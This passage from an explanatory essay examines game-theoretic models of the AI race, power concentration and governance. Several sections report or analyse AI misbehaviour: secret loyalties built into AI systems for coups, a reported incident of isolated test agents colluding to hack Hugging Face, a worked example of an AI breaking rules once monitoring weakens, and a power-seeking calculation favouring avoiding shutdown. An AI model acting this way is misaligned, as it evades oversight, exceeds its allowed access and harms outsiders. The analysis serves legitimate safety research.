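| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The paper describes the models' behaviour as "extreme policies", and Claude Opus 5 is a striking example. It chose Unsafe in almost every decision with a 10% cap and in almost none with a 90% cap, so its average of 33% describes neither case. If two identical players must either always or never choose Unsafe, they score more by always choosing it at the low cap (61 points instead of 59) and never choosing it at the high cap (59 instead of 7). Claude Opus 5's choices nearly match these higher-scoring plans, but that doesn't prove that it calculated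 the payoffs.

Other models nearly always played in the same style. When Pham and colleagues sorted players into four types, 99% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into the most cautious type, compared with 39% of people. A finer sorting produced eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while every run by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

Part of this contrast arises because the human group contained 340 different people, while each model was a single system that made 60 sets of choices. One person who played 60 times might also look uniform. The seven models together varied widely, and even GPT-5.4-nano, the model closest to the human average, had a different mix of styles from the human group.

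A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, while for GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the companies. But even with five facts about the race, including the cap and the round, a statistical model predicted people's choices correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Following the rules and following instructions

A language model can choose Safe or Unsafe without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Its choices also depended on the story around the game, even when the rules were identical. It never chose Unsafe in a story about technology,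 but did so up to about a third of the time in other stories. Larger models may understand the race better, but the paper reports no equivalent test for the seven.

Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive was willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's behaviour in the race is therefore poor evidence of a fixed attitude to risk, since a company using it for advice could change that attitude with one sentence. Among people, results on the gambling task were almost unrelated to their choices in the race.

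The same researchers ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two smallest OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. We can't tell from these results whether extra rivals make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs also changed with the number of companies. When everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 point a round in a race of two but loses 0.2 points a round in a race of five.

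Other experiments suggest that how a model's behaviour changes with the conditions of a game may be more informative than how aggressive it is to begin with. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had four models play a repeated conflict game and varied the number of players, whether they knew when it would end and whether they could communicate. The main effects appeared within each model, although some models were much more belligerent than others from the start. Models may still be poor substitutes for officials. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, cites earlier research in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

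Two earlier experiments included institutions that the race game lacks. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models played a regulator, a developer and a user, and *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) added commentators who could pay to check the developer's claims. But each game had only one developer, so neither experiment tested how rival developers respond to each other.

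### From a £2 prize to a shared disaster

The participants in the human experiment were anonymous, had two minutes for each decision and could lose only a small bonus. Executives have advisers, more time and much more at stake, which might make them more careful, but they also face investors and rivals they know, which might make them less careful. The experiment can't show which differences matter more.

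A bigger difference is that the setback harms only the winner who took the risk, while the feared AI disaster would harm everyone, as in Gan's model. If one setback ruined both players, careful players could lose everything because of a careless rival, so they would have less to gain from caution. But careless players would also be endangering someone else, which might restrain people like those who gave money to their group in public goods experiments. Running this version of the race would show which effect is stronger.

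The results weaken the idea that racers become careful once the danger passes some threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, firms switch from racing to pacing when the hazard is high enough, but people in this experiment behaved almost the same with caps of 60% and 90%. Claude Opus 5 and the Gemini models responded more strongly to the cap, so such theories may describe careful calculation better than quick human decisions. The results also give little support to the view that races are dangerous mainly because reckless people join them.

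Other claims remain untested. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms may race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but participants in this experiment could not refuse to race. Participants also saw their rival's choice, progress and risk after every round, so the experiment did not test secret racing. The experiment also cannot show whether the real AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, because the researchers chose the payoffs.

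### Exercises with officials and experts

Some simulations use players who are closer to the real decision-makers. Rich Girven reports that RAND's team has run 52 two-hour exercises about AGI crises with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which American officials learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

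Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Participants who thought reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage also favoured a more aggressive response. This fits the theoretical finding that the choice between racing and pacing depends on how people value victory and disaster. However, six discussions can't show how common each view is among officials.

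Such exercises also depend on the people who run them. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of the game Intelligence Rising with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players' decision is evidence of how experts may act under pressure, but the moderator decided its consequence.

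RAND's scenario is also limited as a test of the stag hunt because it begins with a rival that has already decided to race. To learn whether experienced officials would hold back if they trusted China to do the same, researchers would need to rerun the exercise with reliable evidence that China had slowed down.

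## Fewer AI developers or more

If rivals can't trust one another to hold back, having fewer of them may help. In most of the race models, a disaster becomes more likely when more developers share the same resources, much as a lake with several owners is more likely to be overfished than one with a single owner. The models of rulers support the opposite conclusion, because someone with no rivals and no limits can take a large part of what others produce.

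### Two arguments about different harms

The case for fewer developers depends on the assumptions that one developer's failure would harm everyone and that precautions take time a developer needs to win. The failure would be an accident in which AI does something its developers did not want. This can happen even if every developer means well.

The case against a single developer assumes that AI does exactly what its owner wants. The harm comes from the owner abusing that control, which can happen only if the owner can gain at other people's expense and nobody can stop them. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that making AI obey its operators would not prevent this, because the operators would then need other people less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise lists takeover by the people who control AI separately from takeover by AI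 itself.

The best number of developers depends on how bad each harm is. The chances in the table are invented. Each harm causes a loss of 100, or 200 if it is twice as bad.

| Developers | Chance of an accident | Chance of abuse | Expected loss if the harms are equally bad | If an accident is twice as bad | If abuse is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 18% | 8% | 26 | 44 | 34 |
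| 5 | 30% | 1% | 31 | 61 | 32 |

One, two or five developers can each be the best number, so a model that counts only accidents or only abuse can't show which is best. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power alone doesn't prove that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how that power would do harm and why nobody could correct it.

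Some people give accidents nearly all the weight because an accident could end humanity. Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against this in "Beyond Existential Risk" (2026). According to Forethought's summary, *Against Maxipok*, they think this century could settle values, institutions and the distribution of power for the long term, so the future could turn out much better or worse even if humanity survives. On that view, a permanent dictatorship is also among the worst risks.

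The two harms also make each other worse. According to Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, people who expect a single AI system to end up in control of everything will try to build it first and give up as much safety as they must to win. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the less teams mind a rival winning, the more careful they are. Limits on what a winner could do to the losers might therefore reduce accidents as well as abuse.

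### The intelligence curse

Olson's stationary bandit leaves his subjects part of their output because he needs them to work. In the earlier example, his revenue peaked at a tax rate of 50%. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could remove this reason for restraint. A resource-rich state can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on taxing their work, and AGI could put other states and companies in the same position.

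The tax model shows how this could happen. Suppose machines account for a share m of potential output and keep running whatever the tax rate, while people work less as the tax rises. If the ruler charges one rate t on everything, his revenue is

100 × t × [1 − (1 − m) × t]

The rate that maximises it is 1/(2 − 2m), up to a limit of 100%.

| Machines' share of potential output | Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for everyone else |
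|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 25% | 67% | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 50% | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The tax rate reaches 100% when machines account for only half of potential output. The ruler would then rather lose everything people produce than leave any of the machines' income untaxed. If he could tax people and machines separately, he would take all the machines' income and still tax people's income at 50%. In the third row, people would then keep 12.5 instead of nothing, but this amount would also shrink to zero as machines took over the remaining work.

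The ruler would also have less reason to pay for public goods. If a school costs 10 and raises output by 30, a ruler who takes half of output gains 5 by building it. If machines can do most of the work its pupils would have done, so that the school raises output by only 4, he loses by building it even if he takes all the output.

These results describe a ruler who cares only about income. An accountable government could tax machines heavily and share the money. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. The curse is a prediction about incentives, and it is most worrying where people's only power over the government comes from the value of their work.

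Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about democracies. He argues that workers and the owners of capital have always depended on each other, and that elites who no longer needed workers would have no incentive to support public education or a basic income. He presents this as an extreme case to prepare for, not the most likely outcome.

He also notes that market concentration depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading AI companies, but the loss of mutual dependence does not. Having more developers would therefore not end the intelligence curse. Twenty competing companies would probably make machine labour cheaper, which would further weaken workers' bargaining position. This is why Drago and Laine's remedies go beyond competition. They want AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, AI systems that answer to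 individual users, and more democratic institutions. They also want better defences against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of catastrophe leads people to call for central control.

### Seizing power with AI

People who want to seize power today need many others to go along with them. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 12%. If machines could replace all but two of the officers, that chance would rise to 81%.

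Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI much more capable than today's could help a small group take over a state:

- **Open loyalty:** a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty:** the head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI. Each generation passes it on, until the military buys and deploys a compromised system.
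- **Exclusive access:** a few executives or officials keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

Davidson and colleagues don't say how many leaders would try this. They argue that the plotters need not plan a coup from the start, since someone who at first wants only a little more power may later see a chance to take much more.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. AI must help a small group gain power, the group must use it to disempower most people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An AI company that overcharges its customers would not qualify. They think AI could entrench a leader by removing the need for a ruling coalition of generals and senior officials, and for ordinary people's labour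 and cooperation.

Davidson and colleagues argue that a single AI project would make a coup more likely. Outsiders would know too little about its methods to check for secret loyalties, and no rival's systems could monitor the project's. The government and the military would also depend on one supplier.

A second supplier can also make a country less safe. Suppose each of two suppliers has an independent 5% chance of selling systems with a secret loyalty. A military that uses one supplier has a 5% chance that all its systems are compromised. If it uses both, that chance falls to 0.25%, but the chance that at least some of its systems are compromised rises to almost 10%. The second supplier makes the country safer if honest systems can stop disloyal ones, and less safe if a few disloyal systems are enough for a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend several suppliers, but note that some past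 coups needed only a few battalions.

### What might still restrain a ruler

Foreign and domestic rivals limit what a ruler can do. He may lose a war if he neglects his economy, and companies may stop building data centres if he seizes the ones they have. But these limits protect the people who own or can build machines more than they protect everyone else. Rivalry can also encourage a government to automate its army quickly, with fewer safeguards. And several developers may not remain close rivals, because AI that automates AI research could give one of them a large lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, if progress were fast enough, that developer could choose whether to share power with others.

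Laws restrain rulers mainly because people refuse to carry out illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues describe a military that trains its AI to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. That AI might carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. They propose rules that require AI systems to follow the law, refuse illegal orders, and report requests for help with a coup.

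Current models provide only a weak check of this kind. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models requests that would shift power. On average, the models refused 23.6% of the requests to take power from someone else. The rate was 13.8% when an individual would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would. Many of the requests concerned ordinary ambitions, such as replacing a colleague, so a low refusal rate isn't always a fault. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have affected their answers.

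Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models. A user who can choose among many models can pick the most compliant one, so refusals are a weaker check when there are more developers. A ruler who controls a model's training could also remove its refusals.

The ruler's dependence on AI could restrain him too. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the same research, pointed out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use people to keep it in check. The AI might then take power for itself, as a competent minister might betray a dictator.

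The risk of losing control to his own AI restrains a ruler only if he recognizes it. An overconfident ruler could cause both harms, by seizing power and then losing it to his machines. Better methods for making AI obedient would reduce this risk, but they would also remove one of a cautious ruler's reasons not to seize power.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026, calls to slow AI development included the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that the essay set out three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

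Embedded evaluators could reduce both harms. They could reveal secret racing, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model this makes restraint easier to sustain. They could also look for secret loyalties, but that requires deeper access, because an evaluator who only tests finished models might miss a well-hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend also checking the training data and the code.

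Coordinating the pace is harder because each company wants the others to slow down first. In *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Kim compares the situation to an arms race.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These measures could catch careless work, but they don't in themselves set a common speed for AI development. The accord is also voluntary, so a company can break it if it sees a large gain in doing so. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Davidson and colleagues would want the legislature and independent experts to have the same information, since the head of state is one of the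 people who might misuse AI.

### The cartel objection

An agreement between leading AI companies to develop more slowly resembles a cartel. In Green and Porter's model, firms limit output to keep prices high. AI companies that agreed to delay new models could similarly save money while their customers waited. Reed Albergotti's argument that a slower pace suits the companies supports this concern.

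In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but warns that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work on frontier AI. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them.

One reply is that an agreement can benefit the companies and still be worthwhile. Suppose a slowdown raises the companies' joint profits by 10 and costs their customers 25. It is good overall if it reduces the expected harm to outsiders by more than 15. But the companies would sign it even if it made nobody safer, so their support isn't evidence that it reduces harm by that much. Someone without a stake in their profits has to estimate the reduction.

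Another reply is that a public authority could set the rule, as Amodei's call for binding federal law implies. The companies would then not need to agree among themselves, and could still compete on price and service. However, incumbents might lobby for rules that only they can afford to follow. A rule that limits dangerous research by anyone is easier to defend than one that limits who may do research. Amodei has expressed discomfort about the concentration of power in his industry (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the 'overnight' and accidental*), but that does not bind his company.

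The usual measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), would not detect such a cartel, because it would stay the same if all the firms agreed on one pace. The index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that the use of leading AI models scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The estimate is also based on how much customers use each company's models, and a company with few customers could still have the most powerful system in its laboratory.

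Akimitsu finds much more concentration among suppliers. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because only one company makes them. A government with influence over such a supplier could use that influence to enforce a safety rule on every developer, or to cut off developers it dislikes. Counting only AI companies therefore leaves out some of the most important holders of power.

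### Four ways to organise development

The main proposals reduce different harms.

| Arrangement | Effect on accidents | Effect on abuse of control |
|---|---|---|
| Merger into one company | ends the race between the merged companies | removes the rivals who could check it |
| Common rule for separate companies | slows the race if someone enforces it | keeps rivals, but gives the enforcer some power |
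| Single public project | ends the race at home, but a foreign rival may speed up | depends on who oversees the project |
| Open release | can slow the race, but gives dangerous tools to more people | spreads access, mostly to those who can afford to use it |

In Gan's model, a merger has little advantage over a common rule. The rule sets the research share that is best for the three laboratories jointly, and a single owner who kept all three running would choose the same share. The benefit comes from deciding the pace together, which doesn't require one person to control all the systems. A merger is easier to enforce, but neither the merged company nor the laboratories under this rule would count the harm to outsiders.

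A public project could take that harm into account, but only if its leaders answer to the public. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, though its tentative guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Centralising would end racing between Western projects, but China might speed up in response. A single project might have better security, but it could also attract more serious attacks. Davidson and colleagues would avoid centralising unless other risks made it necessary. In that case, they would want courts and legislators to oversee the project and several companies to sell access to its models.

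Open release does the most to prevent exclusive access, and in Gan's ideal case it slowed the race as much as a common rule. But if 1,000 people could use a dangerous system and each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. Open release may also spread less power than it seems to. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) point out in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that the best closed models may stay ahead and that people may need a lot of capital to profit from open ones.

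Davidson and colleagues would decide separately for each capability who should have access to it. They would widely share AI that helps with strategy, and give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. Military AI would not be widely available, and several public bodies would oversee it. They aim to ensure that no group ever has sole control of a dangerous capability, even one too dangerous to release to everyone.

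A common rule for separate companies, with outside inspectors, comes closest to reducing both harms because it leaves rivals in place to check one another and makes cutting corners less rewarding. The enforcer, however, could favour some companies or use the inspectors' access for political ends. Dividing enforcement between several bodies would make such abuse harder, but if each body could block development alone, they might also hold back useful work, like the officials who each had a veto over the Moscow shops.

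## Assumptions that fail when the models are applied to AI governance

Many of the race models assume that inspectors can see what each developer is doing, which is necessary for enforcing a common rule. This and other assumptions keep the mathematics manageable but fit AI companies and governments poorly. Dropping some of them barely changes the results, but others matter enough that a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt without them.

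### Governments and companies with one mind

Each country in RAND's model has one set of payoffs, but real governments contain agencies that disagree. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then played down his earlier disagreement with the commerce secretary over such limits, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Companies are divided too. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

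Such divisions affect whether a truce is possible. In the RAND example, racing adds 20 to a country's expected prize. An agency that rates the danger at 10 sees a prisoner's dilemma, and one that rates it at 30 sees a stag hunt. Suppose one country rates the danger at 30 but doesn't know which agency will set policy in the other. If the other country races with probability r, the first expects 60 − 50r from pacing and 50 − 20r from racing, so it should pace only if r is below a third. A 40% chance that hawks will set the other country's policy is enough to make it race, even if most foreign officials would rather pace.

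Internal divisions can also make cheating harder, because employees may expose a secret project just as officers may expose a coup. Replacing most of those employees with AI would weaken this safeguard too.

The models' results are most reliable when one person makes the final decision. Bessent said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". But an agreement to slow down would have to last for years, and elections or boardroom disputes could change who decides.

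### Risks that everyone knows and agrees on

The models' thresholds depend on the chance of disaster, and published estimates of that chance differ greatly. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports estimates by AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of AI researchers. The table compares the median answers with the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan used.

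| Source | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI leads to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% |
| AI Futures Project | catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff | 75% |

The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. The 75% figure applies only if developers race, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. But Karger's two groups answered the same question, and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight after months of exchanging arguments.

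These differences are large enough to reverse a model's conclusion. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh, firms race if the hazard is below 5% a year and pace if it is above 10%. Even if the experts' 3% risk fell entirely within two years, the hazard would be about 1.5% a year, so the firms would race. A 75% risk over 18 months implies a hazard of about 92% a year, so they would pace.

The size of the risk also affects why laboratories race. At a 75% risk, Gan has to assume a strong commercial prize to explain why laboratories would devote half their computing power to capability research. Below about 11.8%, they would devote at least half even with no prize for speed, because a month's delay would reduce each laboratory's risk too little to be worth the wait.

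The models still show what a developer should do at a given level of risk, but they can't show what the level of risk is. Even an accurate estimate would not determine what governments do. In a paper collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

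### One winner takes everything

The prisoner's dilemma in the RAND example assumes the loser can't copy most of what the winner has. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best public evidence on how fast others catch up. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates how far they trail the leading models. In September 2026 the leading closed model scored 58 on an index of model ability (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*). The Chinese company Xiaomi said its new open-weight model scored 46.3, ahead of its open-weight rivals (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*). That gap is substantial, but it doesn't show how many months catching up will take. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so a developer's true lead may be longer.

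A short lag could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself. In Gan's takeoff scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so the first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half only about three. A rival three months behind would have made only half the gain when the leader finished. The rival would speed up as well, but the leader would have three months to act.

Whether three months would be enough depends on what the leader could do with them. Fearon argues in his paper for Kreps and colleagues that even a large lead in AI would not let a country safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. To disarm the rival, the country would have to destroy the whole arsenal in an attack it could never test under real conditions, while the rival used decoys, moved its weapons and kept key systems off networks.

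Fearon's argument weakens the winner-takes-all assumption for the United States and China, because the loser could still retaliate. Countries without nuclear weapons have much less of this protection, and a company that loses its customers to a faster rival has none.

### Rivals who can see each other

A threat to retaliate deters cheating only if the other side notices the cheating in time. Computing use is the easiest part of AI development to check, because training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres large enough to see from space. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its work. If 1% of the chips took part in a secret project, a random sample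 of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Sampling works only for chips that inspectors know about. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told Congress in December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Chinese companies had also been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, a practice the United States has since tried to stop. A count of the chips inside China would have missed both the smuggled chips and the rented computing power.

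Even a complete count of chips wouldn't show what a developer had achieved with them. Better methods can produce a stronger model from the same computing power, and a model kept inside the company may leave no public trace. Outside evaluators could see such models, but the American companies' promises to admit evaluators don't let China check, or let Americans into Chinese laboratories.

Military AI is even harder to monitor. In their paper for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because civilian and military systems are often so similar that an inspector would need access to a state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others could verify. This would help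 with one of Jervis's two conditions, that states can distinguish threatening arms from harmless ones, but it would not reveal how fast anyone was developing civilian AI.

Sarah Kreps sees the long period of uncertainty before AGI as the main danger, and thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself leads developers to cut corners. Racing also gives each side a reason to hide what it has, which weakens Kreps's case.

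### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

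In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Nine days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to let AI launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

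The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of AI talks between China and the United States, but it is unclear whether that round took place. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published on 24 November 2026, suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December.

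None of this lets either country check how fast the other is developing AI, so it can't support a truce that relies on retaliation. The incident channel could still prevent some false alarms. In the earlier example with Ann and Ben, an honest round looked like cheating 10% of the time, and the resulting punishments cut their average payoff from 3 to 2.43. If better communication reduced false alarms to 2% and cheating was as easy to detect as before, three-round punishments would be enough to deter cheating, and the average payoff would rise to 2.89. But a cheat would also claim that an incident was an accident, so the channel helps only if the two sides can back up their explanations with evidence.

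### A game whose rules never change

Players in the models choose between fixed options with fixed payoffs, but governments and companies can change both. For example, a government can use export controls to lower a rival's chance of winning, and the rival can respond by changing its own options. Gulf News reports that the latest controls have slowed some Chinese models, and that Alibaba is training its next model on chips it designed itself.

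Besides racing or pacing, a government could sabotage a rival's data centres, which the model leaves out. In the RAND example with a cost of 10, a country gets 70 by racing alone and 60 if both pace. Suppose the pacing country had a 30% chance of detecting the race and wrecking the project, which would leave the racer with 20. Racing alone would then be worth 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55, less than the 60 from pacing together, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. This calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage leads to war. Mueller notes that a victim may not know who carried out a covert attack, which makes it hard to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate.

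A new rule does not always change the players' incentives. Gan applied his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and found that the accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain just as much from going faster.

How people talk about AI development can also change the game. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and makes cooperation harder. It may also persuade others to start racing. In the RAND example with a cost of 30, a country paces only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below a third. If aggressive speeches raise its estimate from 25% to 40%, it races, and its rival then has good reason to race too.

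History offers some support for this worry. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, 2022) describes how the United States raced to build more missiles around 1960 because it wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) disputes the claim that China was racing the United States to superintelligence. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) rejects the term "arms race" for military AI, but says competition could still push armed forces to use unsafe systems.

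American leaders still talk about a race while they negotiate. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China but also said that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI is his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). Such remarks matter most in a stag hunt, where they can destroy trust, because in a prisoner's dilemma both sides would race anyway. Companies also compete for customers and investors whatever politicians say, so rhetoric can explain only part of the race.

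### AI as a prize that never acts

In most of the race models, AI is a prize that a developer wins, and its danger is represented by a probability. These models don't include AI systems that pursue their own goals.

Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, offered a formal definition of power for a single agent. An agent's power in a situation s is the average, over many possible goals, of how well it could do from there:

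POWER(s) = (1 − δ)/δ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

For each goal, V*(s) is the highest total the agent can expect to earn from s onwards, R(s) is what it earns in s itself, and δ is the discount factor. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. A goal gives each outcome a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent's power is the average value it can get across goals. This is 1/2 once it is off, the average value of one outcome, and 3/4 if it stays on, the average value of the best of three. For three quarters of goals, a patient agent does better by staying on, because each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping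 options open is the best policy for most goals.

This kind of power-seeking differs from seeking control over other people, because the agent in the example has nobody to control. The theorem also assumes that agents pursue their goals perfectly, which training may not achieve. It gives a reason to expect a very capable planner to seek power, but not an estimate of how often real systems will do so.

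*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extended the definition to measure a player's power by how well the player could respond to what the others do. In one game, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other wins if they differ, and the winner gets 1. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 0.5, so their power adds up to 1. If one always shows heads while the other still chooses at random, the other could win every time and has a power of 1. The player who always shows heads still has a power of 0.5, so the total is 1.5.

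Stavrianos and Turner showed that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' total power is lowest when everyone plays well. At that minimum, one player can gain power only if another loses it. But when players share a goal, all of them can gain power together. An AI's search for power is therefore most threatening when its goals conflict with people's and total power is already at its minimum.

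An incident in July 2026 showed that AI systems can act against outsiders before any developer has won a race. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents gained access as a means to another goal, which fits the idea behind Turner's theorem, but one test of hacking skills can't show that most goals lead to such behaviour.

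If AI systems respond to how closely people watch them, the danger may rise abruptly as developers cut corners. Suppose a system gains 4 by breaking its rules unnoticed and loses 6 if someone catches it. If it acts to maximise its payoff, it breaks the rules only when the chance of being caught is below 40%. If a developer reduces monitoring so that this chance falls from 70% to 50%, the system still obeys, but a further fall to 30% leads it to break the rules. A model with a single fixed probability of disaster would miss this threshold. The race models' conclusion that haste is dangerous still holds, but their estimates of how much danger a little more speed adds may be badly wrong.

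### Why simple models are still useful

In *Economics Rules* (2015), the economist Dani Rodrik argues that an unrealistic assumption is a problem only if it is "critical", meaning that a more realistic one would substantially change the conclusion. Simple models make such assumptions easier to find because they isolate one mechanism at a time.

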